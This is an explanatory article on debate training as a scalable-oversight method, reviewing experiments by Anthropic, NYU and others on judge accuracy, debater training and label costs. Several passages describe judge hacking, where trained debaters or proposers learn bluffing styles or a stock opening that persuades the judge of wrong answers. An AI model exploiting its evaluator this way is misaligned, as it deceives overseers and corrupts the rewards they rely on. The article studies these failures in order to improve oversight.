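# Debate training for language models and the human judgments it needs

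## What is debate training, and whose judgments does it use?

In debate training, two copies of a language model argue about a question, a judge decides which argued better, and the verdict becomes the reward used to update the model's weights. It is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot check. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Debate adds an opponent whose reward depends on exposing what the rater missed.

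*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the idea as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without considering every possible destination.

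All of this rests on an empirical claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where the claim holds, a model that trains against itself for long enough should find that honesty wins. Where it fails, for some kind of question or some kind of judge, the same training produces a more skilful liar. (Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, in which a debate lets a limited judge settle much harder problems than it could by checking an answer alone.)

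"Multi-agent debate" can also mean a cooperative method in which several models propose solutions to a question and revise them after reading each other's, as in *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). That method is a way to get better answers from models in use. The 2018 proposal uses debate to train the model, which can then answer without debating.

### One training step in each format

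Anthropic published pseudo-code for assigned-side debate in an autumn 2023 progress update. The program draws a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and prompts the same model twice, once to defend A and once to defend B. Neither copy sees the other's argument. A judge model reads the question and both arguments and outputs a score, called a logit, for each answer. If A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.4, the judge gives A a 69% probability. The argument for A earns a reward of +0.8 and the argument for B earns −0.8, and a reinforcement-learning update makes arguments like the winning one more likely. The debater's reward does not depend on which answer is right.

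Assigning sides departs from the original game, in which Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, so that neither has to lie. In an assigned-side debate, one copy must defend the wrong answer every time. Irving and colleagues also ran experiments like this, and there is a decent reason to do so. If the honest side beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model free to choose should learn it. But in an assigned-side debate the model is given the answers along with the question, so it learns only how to argue for an answer, not how to choose one.

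A proposer-critic debate also trains the model to produce the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this format on competition-style mathematics. As proposer, the model reasons privately and writes a solution ending in a final answer. As critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a short attack on it. A weaker judge model, whose weights never change, reads both and votes on whether the final answer is correct. The program samples that vote eight times. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. About half of each training batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic.

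The critic's reward is one minus the proposer's, so the critic gains as much when the judge rejects a correct answer as when the judge rejects a wrong one. Whether its attacks help the judge depends on how well it can detect errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on code and logic problems, debate improved the reward labels only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge could.

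### The baselines

The simplest alternative to debate is direct labelling, where a person marks each answer right or wrong. Answer-only training keeps the model judge but removes the critic, so comparing it with debate isolates what the critic adds. Kenton and colleagues call their version RLAIF-A, after reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) also removes the judge and rewards the model for matching an answer key. Kenton and colleagues treat RLVR as an approximate ceiling, but it can't replace debate in the cases debate is meant for, because those have no answer key.

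In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is required to be dishonest whenever the assigned answer is wrong. Consultancy scores need more careful interpretation because they depend heavily on how gullible the judge is. A judge that believes every consultant is right exactly 50% of the time, but the same judge would be right 90% of the time with a model that picks its own answers and is correct nine times in ten. Part of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from forcing the consultant to lie so often. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, sided with the consultant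 72% of the time before they retrained it.

Researchers have built fairer versions of consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues use double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither consultant sees the other's case. The difference in results between double consultancy and debate measures what refutation contributes. Some authors also use "consultancy" for answer-only training, in which nobody assigns the model an answer.

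### The QuALITY reading test

Much of the work on assigned-side debate uses one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts. The texts average some 5,000 tokens, and many are mid-century science-fiction stories. Annotators with unlimited time checked that each question had one clear answer. Five others had 45 seconds per question to skim the text and choose an answer. The questions that most skimmers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the total. Even with the full text, new readers voting in groups of three got only 89.1% of a sample of HARD questions right.

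Michael and colleagues cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting, and hid the story from the judge. In an invented example, the question is why Captain Oru turns the ship around. Answer A is that she wants to rescue a stowaway, and answer B is that the fuel is running out. The debater for B quotes the line "The gauge read empty", and the software confirms that those words appear in the story. The debater for A quotes a line from the next page, "She tapped the glass and the needle swung to full." Both quotations are genuine, but the judge cannot discover that the first is misleading unless A's debater finds and quotes the second.

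Limits on quotation keep the debaters from pasting in the story. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 quoted characters per turn, so one round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Anthropic set no cap, but found that debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training.

The baseline for measuring what a debate adds is the accuracy of a blind judge, who sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. A blind judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues' human judges started out close to undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Anthropic's blind model judge picked the right answer about 67% of the time. If a model judge with that baseline scores 75% after a debate, it has gained about 8 percentage points, rather than the 25 that a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

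Hiding the story from the judge simulates debaters who are more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues, who hid images from a judge in their own small experiment, described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". It is unclear how good a substitute this is. A judge who cannot see a text can accept a verified quotation from it as fact, but a judge who cannot follow a proof has nothing equivalent to rely on. Arnesen and colleagues concede that their setup may be a poor proxy for gaps in reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the judge reads the same problem as the debaters but is a weaker model.

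### Where the judgments go

A debate experiment can use judgments in four places, and any claim that debate saves human effort depends on which of the four are counted.

Some human labels are used to train the judge. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts from two earlier collections of debates and consultancies. In part of its experiment, Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debater on QuALITY's correct answers. Those answers are treated as ground truth, but they are majority votes of paid readers, from a process that cost Pang and colleagues $9.10 per question. Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model as the judge without further training, so they collected no labels for it. Irving and colleagues had earlier described an intermediate option, in which people judge some debates and a model trained on their verdicts judges the rest. They expected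 that model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed, but did not show, that judging is easier than debating.

Training a judge on the right answers also changes what an experiment tests. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it together with the debaters would assume knowledge of the truth that debate is supposed to provide. Anthropic planned to avoid this problem by training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task.

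Judge calls, the queries to a model judge that produce rewards, are by far the most numerous judgments and take no human time. Kenton and colleagues used eight for every debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a study of debate in 2026, imitated training with best-of-N, drawing N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. That makes 50,000 finished debates to score, for about $3 of computing, and no budget would cover human judges for that many.

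Labels used to choose the prompts, the length limits and when to stop training are the easiest to overlook. In the answer-only runs of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. Finding the peak required an answer key, so a study that reports peak accuracy relies on ground truth even if ground truth wasn't used in training. Arcadia Alignment likewise used correct answers to choose its first set of questions, keeping those that its debater model solved less than 60% of the time. A developer working on a task with no answer key would have to pay people to check samples or make these choices without labels.

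The last place a verdict may be needed is final use, depending on the format. A model trained as a proposer answers without a debate or a verdict. An assigned-side debate produces no answer until the judge rules, so every new question requires another verdict, from a person if the judge is human.

Researchers disagree about how much of this needs people. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) argued that models were not very good at judging or debating, and that debate would probably need human feedback on the scale of RLHF. Two years later, Kenton and colleagues trained models with no new human verdicts, but on mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong.

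### Three outcomes that can come apart

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Arnesen and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same model. Win rate is how often a debater persuades the judge, whether or not the debater is right. Two identical copies split their wins evenly on average, so Arnesen and colleagues compute win rate from a tournament between versions saved at different points in training. The versions debate every question twice, swapping sides. The proposer's accuracy is how often its answer matches the answer key, whatever the verdict. Arcadia Alignment calls this the metric it ultimately cares about. Assigned-side experiments cannot measure it, because their debaters never choose an answer.

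The table below gives invented figures for a proposer over 100 questions. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues use to grade the judge. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

| | Correct answers (accepted) | Wrong answers (accepted) | Win rate | Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
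| Before training | 60 (48) | 40 (12) | 60% | 60% | 76% | 0.50 |
| Proposer learns to bluff | 50 (45) | 50 (35) | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Critic learns to bluff | 70 (14) | 30 (3) | 17% | 70% | 41% | 0.12 |

In the second row, the proposer has learned a confident style that gets wrong answers past the judge, which is called judge hacking. It gives ten fewer correct answers but wins twenty more verdicts, and its reward depends only on the verdicts. Arcadia Alignment saw this pattern on ten programming questions. The more strongly it selected for solutions the judge favored, the more often the proposer won and the less often it was right. Adding a critique lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. Ten questions is a very small sample, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in their answer-only training.

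In the third row, the critic has learned to attack every answer and the judge rejects most correct ones, yet the proposer has improved. This is possible because the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones, so correct answers are still rewarded more often. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would score 70%, compared with 41% for this judge, but would give the proposer no incentive to give correct answers over wrong ones.

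## Does a judge improve when it is trained on labelled debates?

Off-the-shelf language models do not reliably become more accurate by reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known developments in science and technology. They asked weaker models, which had not been trained to judge debates, for a verdict before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

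A developer could try to improve a judge by training it on labelled debates. Anthropic did this in 2023, using the correct answers as labels. In 2024, Arnesen's team at New York University used the verdicts of human judges instead.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Anthropic wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. It used the two-answer version of QuALITY, hid the story from the judge, and set aside 500 randomly chosen questions for validation, leaving 1,586 for training. The debater and the judge both started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2.

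Anthropic limited each side to a single opening statement because its earlier models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The debaters had to guess the other side's best points and answer them in advance. The judge therefore reads something close to double consultancy, although Anthropic's debater, unlike a consultant, was rewarded in training for beating a rival argument. The experiment tests whether a judge can learn to compare two one-sided cases, but it doesn't test whether a judge can learn to follow an exchange.

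Anthropic told the judge to trust only quotations that the software had verified, but a harmless copying error could make a quotation fail the check. In one published debate, the debaters disagreed about whether a character named Dan takes his companion to a time-machine factory or to a prison. The debater arguing for the factory had verified quotations in which Dan looks up a firm called "Time, Incorporated". The debater arguing for the prison, which is the right answer, quoted Dan's remark "This is where they do time", but the software marked that quotation as unverified. A judge that followed its instructions exactly would ignore the best evidence for the right answer.

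Anthropic rewarded the debater based on the judge's logits and on the score from a preference model, which rates text by how much people would like it. It later found that the preference model's reward made little difference. On a random share of the questions, the program also trained the judge. It gave the judge the question, the two answers and both arguments, and updated the judge's weights to favour the correct answer. It trained the blind judge on the same questions.

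| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge with arguments seems to have become better at using them, which would explain the rise in the second column. A judge trained on correct answers might also learn to spot them without any argument, for instance because question writers tend to phrase the right option more carefully. The blind judge had the same chance to learn such patterns, but its accuracy on new questions didn't change, so they don't explain the rise. Anthropic concluded that the blind judge had only memorised the training answers. Better debaters are also an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic scored each version of the judge on debates pooled from all its debaters.

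The control does not rule out a benefit from seeing the same stories in training. Anthropic drew the validation questions at random and does not mention keeping questions about the same story together. A judge shown quotations from a story in training could therefore have retained them and used them on a validation question about that story. The blind judge was never shown quotations, so it could not have benefited in the same way. The effect may well be small after 50 steps, but Arnesen and colleagues guarded against it by dropping test questions that shared a story with their training transcripts.

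The 10.7-point gap measures how much the arguments help a blind judge, who cannot see the story. It does not show whether a debate works better than paying someone to read the story and mark the answer. The blind judge is also no substitute for such a labeller, and Anthropic was not particularly trying to match a judge who could read the passage.

For an accuracy near 75% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The final gap over the blind judge is nearly four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for the judge's own improvement of 4.6 points is weaker. If the measurements at steps 0 and 50 were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to +10 points. But the judge answered the same 500 questions both times, which usually makes a comparison more precise. If training changed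 whether the judge was right on fewer than a quarter of them, the improvement would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Anthropic did not publish the question-by-question results needed to check this, and it reported only one training run.

### What training the judge did and did not fix

The debater improved too. Later versions beat earlier ones, and picking the best of several arguments helped further. If debate works as hoped, better debaters should make the judge more accurate, especially, perhaps, a trained one. Anthropic plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, for debates between equally strong opponents, and saw no strong effect. Anthropic called this unfortunate but doubted that it should count much against debate, and thought the models' limited abilities were a more likely cause.

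The data are equally consistent with that reading and with a less encouraging one, in which training improves the arguments for wrong answers as much as the arguments for right ones. Arnesen and colleagues did later find a positive relationship, using different debaters and a judge whose weights stayed fixed.

Training the judge also helped when one debater was stronger than the other. The judge's accuracy in these debates depended heavily on whether the stronger debater had the true answer, but the step-50 judge coped with such mismatches notably better than earlier versions. Training also dealt with a case of judge hacking. While the judge was still frozen, the debater found a stock opening that persuaded the judge. It conceded that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then insisted that a closer look favoured the wrong one. This stopped being a problem once Anthropic trained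 the judge in parallel. Anthropic gave no figures for this result, but it is a decent argument for continuing to train a judge during debate training, because the judge can learn to resist a trick soon after the debater finds it. However, each correction needs a correct answer to the same kind of question that the debaters are arguing about.

### The NYU judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first and then froze it. They started from GPT-4-Turbo, which could already pick winners fairly well, and wanted to fix two faults.

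One weakness of the judge before training was that it agreed too readily with a lone consultant. If half the consultants are honest, a judge that sides with the consultant 72% of the time can be correct in at most 78% of consultancies, because even if it believes every honest consultant, it must also believe 44% of the dishonest ones. Fixing this made consultancy a tougher baseline for debate to beat, since the weakness does less damage in debate, where the judge hears from both sides.

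The other fault was poor calibration. When a well-calibrated judge puts 70% on an answer, that answer is correct about 70% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, with its probabilities bunched near 0% and 100%. This would barely affect its accuracy as a judge, since a verdict counts as correct whenever the right answer gets more than 50%. It matters much more for training, because the NYU team rewarded each speech with the confidence that the judge was expected to have in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. If the judge puts 99% on both a good speech and a slightly better one, they earn the same reward, and the debater can't learn from the difference between them.

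The training set had 1,611 transcripts, 851 from debates and 760 from consultancies, each labelled with a human judge's verdict and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Arnesen and colleagues built the set from the data they had used to fine-tune their debaters and consultants. The debaters' share of that data came from only 432 debates, so some debates probably appear more than once, and the set may contain fewer than 1,611 separate human judgments.

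The labels were also noisy, because the human judges were wrong in roughly 10% of cases and the NYU team did not correct them against the answer key. For some consultancies, the model saw only the first round of speeches, while the person who supplied the verdict had read three rounds. But human verdicts have an advantage over Anthropic's approach, because a developer could collect them for questions that have no answer key. The quality of the resulting judge then depends on how well people judge debates.

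Fine-tuning made the model more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts, for both debate and consultancy. The best probabilities came from how likely the model was to name each debater as the winner, rather than from the percentage it wrote. Before fine-tuning, those probabilities had also clustered near 0% and 100%.

The judge's calibration did not carry over perfectly to new consultants. The consultants in its training transcripts were people or GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the NYU team's own consultant was a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Before that consultant had trained against the judge, the judge accepted its answer only 36% of the time. The judge had previously accepted consultants' answers too often, but now it rejected them too often. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the new consultant's arguments were either weaker than the ones the judge had learned from or unfamiliar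 to it. As the consultant trained, the figure rose to about 50%.

### Does a trained judge go out of date?

A judge trained on today's debaters will later have to judge better ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this problem with judges that read a question and two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and choose between them. Nobody argues for either answer, so the results apply to debate only by analogy.

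Singh and colleagues mainly used olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and newer, stronger ones, which solved 42–50%. The researchers trained each of three judge models by three methods, once on 70,000 pairs of answers from the weaker models and once on 70,000 pairs from the stronger ones. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

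All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong answers than on weak ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that judges fail to keep up with stronger answers. But the three models also did worse on strong answers before any judge training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Much of the drop may be because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

When tested on the same strong answers, judges trained on new, strong answers outscored judges trained on old, weak ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Training on old answers was still much better than no training. With the most effective method, the largest judge scored 38% on strong answers before training, 65% after training on weak answers and 71% after training on strong ones. On a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the benefit of training on new answers rather than old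 ones was smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

A developer could give the old judge some extra training on new answers instead of retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues conclude that this removes most of the advantage of retraining, but their published accuracies suggest that most of it remains. In the version they highlight, the extra training raised the three judges' accuracy on strong answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and left them 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the retrained judges. They report the remaining advantage of retraining as the same 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, so they may have subtracted the wrong pair of accuracies.

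New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new models did. The best judge scored 81% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71% on questions it had never seen. It had scored about 38% on both before training, so the ten-point gap reflects familiarity with the questions, not their difficulty.

Debate training could make a judge outdated faster than in Singh and colleagues' study, where the models improved for reasons unrelated to the judges. Training constantly changes a debater, and it favors changes that win that particular judge's vote. But the debater's opponent also improves and can expose its tricks. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate kept their frozen judge robust throughout reinforcement learning on mathematics. They had never fine-tuned that judge on debates, however, so their result can't show how long the benefits of such fine-tuning last.

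### How many labels does a judge need?

No debate experiment appears to have varied the number of labels used to train the judge. The NYU team trained on a single set of transcripts of fixed size. Anthropic measured accuracy at three points in training, but did not report how many labelled debates the judge had seen by each point, and the debater was changing too. Singh and colleagues used 70,000 pairs for mathematics and 10,000 for the multiple-choice questions, but the two sizes can't be compared because the subjects differ.

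So nobody knows whether the NYU judge needed fewer than 1,611 transcripts or far more. Anthropic believed more tasks and more data would help its judge and debater most, but this was a guess about what to try next. Researchers could test the effect of more data directly by training copies of one judge on, say, 100, 400 and 1,600 human verdicts, then comparing their accuracy on new questions with the same debaters. The NYU team already had enough transcripts to do this.

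## Does training debaters to win make a fixed judge more accurate?

The best evidence that training debaters to win can make a fixed judge more accurate comes from New York University. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a judge, froze it, and then trained a small language model to win debates in front of it. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, even though the debaters were not rewarded for helping it. Accuracy did not rise when the team trained the same model to persuade the judge as a lone consultant. A year earlier, Anthropic had seen no strong effect of debater skill on judge accuracy.

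Training debaters to win makes a fixed judge only slightly more accurate. Rebuttal probably contributes little to this gain, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be a large part of why debate works.

### Learning to sound like a debater

The same model argued both sides: Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, in a version that GradientAI had adapted to read texts as long as the QuALITY stories. Each debate had two turns. In the first, the debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's. In the second, each had read both openings and could reply. The judge then read all four speeches.

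Llama was a poor debater at first. In one published debate, the question is what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, and the two answers are "To live with him for awhile" and "To marry him forever". Before training, the model began with "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge", never quoted the story, and repeated much of its opening in its reply.

Arnesen and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train the debater to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People had written 564 of these for Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment. GPT-4-Turbo had written the other 2,010 for a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan, in which each speech was the best of 32 attempts. Arnesen and colleagues mixed in 1,716 general instruction-following examples so that the model would not lose that ability. They trained the consultant the same way on 2,530 consultancy speeches. The speeches are demonstrations, not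 human labels, so a count of labels alone would leave out the time people spent writing some of them.

After this stage, the debater left out pleasantries and quoted the story. But in the debate about the girlfriend, one side got stuck repeating a sentence about the man's internal monologue until it ran out of space.

### Two versions of every speech

Arnesen and colleagues next trained the model to win using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. They preferred it to standard reinforcement learning because it is easier to implement and tune. DPO requires pairs of speeches written for the same side at the same point in a debate, and the NYU version also requires a score for each speech.

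They got these by branching each debate. The program picks one side as the target. In the first turn, the target writes two alternative openings and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate. In each version, the target then writes two alternative replies and the opponent writes one. The judge reads each of the four resulting transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's answer.

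Suppose the judge's confidence is 80% or 60% after the first opening, depending on the reply, and 55% or 35% after the second. Each reply's score is the judge's confidence in the one transcript that contains it. Each opening's score is the average over its two transcripts, which is 70% for the first and 45% for the second. The branched debate therefore yields three pairs: the two openings, the two replies to the first opening, and the two replies to the second.

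### From confidence to preference

Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. The model would learn the same lesson from a speech that beat its rival by 70% to 45% as from one that won by 70% to 69%. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores r₁ and r₂, the target preference for the first is

T = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ, set to 7 for debate, controls how strongly a difference in score affects the preference. With the two openings above, T is σ(7 × 0.25), or 85%. With scores of 70% and 69%, T is 52%, so the pair counts as nearly a tie.

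The model's own preference depends on how training has changed the probability of each speech:

M = σ(β(g₁ − g₂))

In this formula, g is the logarithm of a ratio, the speech's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss that training tries to minimise is

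Loss = −T log M − (1 − T) log(1 − M) − α × (likelihood of the better speech)

The terms with T and M are the cross-entropy between the two preferences, which is smallest when M equals T. This happens when g₁ − g₂ = (γ/β)(r₁ − r₂), which is 14 times the difference in score. For the two openings this is 3.5, so training should multiply the odds of the first opening over the second by e^3.5, or about 33. For scores of 70% and 69%, it should multiply the odds by only 1.15. Ordinary DPO sets T to 1 for every pair, so its loss keeps falling as g₁ − g₂ grows, however slight the judge's preference was.

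The last term, which has a small weight (α = 0.005), discourages the model from making both speeches less likely. Cross-entropy alone would allow this as long as the worse speech's probability fell further, because it depends only on the difference between g₁ and g₂. The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect and is presumably a misprint. It also describes the learning rate for the second round of debate training as lower than the usual 10⁻⁵, but prints the value as 5⁻⁵, which is higher. Both are worth checking against the published code before repeating the experiment.

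Debaters became more persuasive when training kept the size of the difference between scores. After one iteration of training, a version that used the logarithm of the judge's confidence as its score beat ordinary DPO in 67% of debates, and one that used the logit beat it in 71%. A version that used the confidence itself narrowly beat both, so Arnesen and colleagues adopted it. They compared the versions by win rate, which requires running the judge but not knowing the correct answers.

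### About 20,000 judge calls

The NYU team ran two iterations of DPO. Each used 1,252 questions from QuALITY's training set and branched every question twice, once with each side as the target, for a total of 2,504 branched debates. Each branched debate produced three preference pairs, which gives the 7,512 pairs reported in the paper. According to the appendix, the judge scored four transcripts per branched debate, or 10,016 per iteration.

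| | Per branched debate | Per iteration | Both iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches written | 9 | 22,536 | 45,072 |
| Preference pairs | 3 | 7,512 | 15,024 |
| Judge calls | 4 | 10,016 | 20,032 |

These figures cover only the data for the main debater. The consultant, the trials of other reward functions and the final tests all needed additional judge calls.

None of the 20,032 verdicts came from a person. Arnesen and colleagues rightly stress that accuracy rose even though the rewards did not depend on the correct answers. But the correct answers were still needed to set up the debates, because every debate was between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A developer with a truly open question could not guarantee that either side was right. In his 2024 talk, Michael, a co-author of the NYU experiment, called the choice between two wrong answers an underexplored problem, because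 it is unclear which verdict would push the model in the right direction.

The two iterations are also a limited form of self-play. The imitation-trained model debated itself to produce the first batch of pairs, and the model trained on that batch debated itself to produce the second. The team then went back to the imitation-trained model and trained it on both batches together. The final model never faced its own latest arguments during training, so it could not learn to counter any new trick it picked up in the last iteration. Reinforcement learning that generates fresh debates throughout training puts more pressure on both the debaters and the judge.

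### Stronger debaters and a more accurate judge

Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of the debater saved during the final iteration, using 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. The imitation-trained model won 31% of its debates against the average version, and the fully trained model won 67%. Many of those opponents were also well trained, so these figures understate the improvement. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its direct debates with the imitation-trained model.

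In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge's accuracy is how often the copy arguing for the right answer wins. That share rose by 4 percentage points with training, so training must have helped that copy slightly more than its opponent.

Training seems to have helped honest and dishonest consultants equally. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but its accuracy, which averaged 68%, did not improve. If accuracy stayed at 68% throughout training, the judge's acceptance rate would have risen from 54% to 68% for honest consultants and nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%, for dishonest ones.

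The paper tests the debate and consultancy trends separately and does not report whether they differ, so the contrast between them is less certain than it looks. In a second experiment with only one turn, the judge tended to be more accurate when consultants were stronger, but the relationship was too noisy to be statistically significant.

The hidden-information setup also created an unusual gap between debater and judge. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter model that had read the story, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that hadn't. When Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation-trained debater which answer it would rather defend, it chose correctly only 66% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to answer questions. The judge was right in 77% of debates, averaged over the course of training. It was therefore inferring the answer from quotations that a weaker model had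 found, rather than relying on a debater that knew the answers. This result is useful, but it falls short of showing that a weak judge can supervise a stronger reasoner.

The paper does not report whether the fully trained debater was itself better at choosing the right answer. Michael said in his talk that debate had so far made supervisors more accurate, but the goal is to make the trained models more accurate.

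### How certain is the 4-point gain?

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for the gain, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain this large in fewer than one in a million experiments. This p-value is surprisingly small for 433 questions, and they don't name the test they used.

Four points on 433 questions is about 17 extra correct verdicts. Suppose the team had compared one verdict per question before training with one after. In the most favourable case, training would have corrected 17 verdicts and spoiled none, giving a p-value of 2 × (1/2)¹⁷, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still at least 15 times too large. If the before and after verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points and the p-value about 0.16.

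The test must therefore have used more information. The team might have collected several verdicts per question, pooled all the saved versions of the debater, or compared the judge's confidences instead of its verdicts. With independent verdicts, a p-value of 10⁻⁶ would take roughly 5,300 verdicts per version, or 12 per question. But verdicts from repeated debates on one question are not independent, because some questions are easier for the honest side every time. Nor are verdicts from two versions saved close together, which are almost the same model. If the test treated such verdicts as independent, the true p-value is larger than reported. Resampling whole questions instead of single debates would give a safer estimate.

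Two findings are better evidence for the gain in judge accuracy than its p-value. Accuracy rose with debater skill both on questions where the imitation-trained debater chose the right answer and on questions where it chose the wrong one. It also rose in the one-turn experiment, for which Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate debater from scratch by the same method. Both training runs therefore gave the same result, although they used the same dataset and the same kind of judge.

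### Seeing both sides

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways, and Arnesen and colleagues designed their baselines to separate these differences. Ensembled consultancy runs two ordinary (single) consultancies, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities, while double consultancy shows the judge both cases together. Both use the same consultant as single consultancy, so they change how the judge reads the arguments but not how the consultant is trained.

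In the table, "easier" questions are the 66% on which the imitation-trained debater chose the right answer, and "harder" ones are the rest.

| Format | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
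| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's general tendency to believe or doubt consultants. A sceptical judge might give an honest consultant a 45% chance of being right and a dishonest one a 20% chance. It would reject both, and so get one verdict right and one wrong. But a 20% chance for the wrong answer implies an 80% chance for the right one. Averaging 45% and 80% gives the right answer a 62.5% chance, so the judge picks it. Averaging alone accounted for 4 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate.

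Reading both cases together added another 3 points, presumably because the judge could directly compare the evidence for the two answers. Consultants never reply to anyone, so rebuttal can't explain either gain. The remaining 2 points come from everything that distinguishes debate from double consultancy, including rebuttal and the effect of training against an opponent.

The one-turn experiment helps to tell these apart. Debaters with one turn can't rebut each other, yet the judge was just as accurate after one turn as after two. Khan's team had found the same with debaters whose weights they did not train, as had *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. To the judge, a one-turn debate looks identical to double consultancy, and before DPO the judge did equally well with both. By halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than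 with any version of the consultant. The only remaining difference was that the debater, unlike the consultant, had been trained to beat a rival case.

Competition during training seems to have produced most of debate's 2-point lead over double consultancy, and rebuttal during the debate little or none of it. The lead comes almost entirely from the harder questions, where it was 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This would be encouraging if it held up, since debate is meant for questions that models find hard. But there were only about 150 harder questions, and the paper reports no test of the difference between harder and easier questions.

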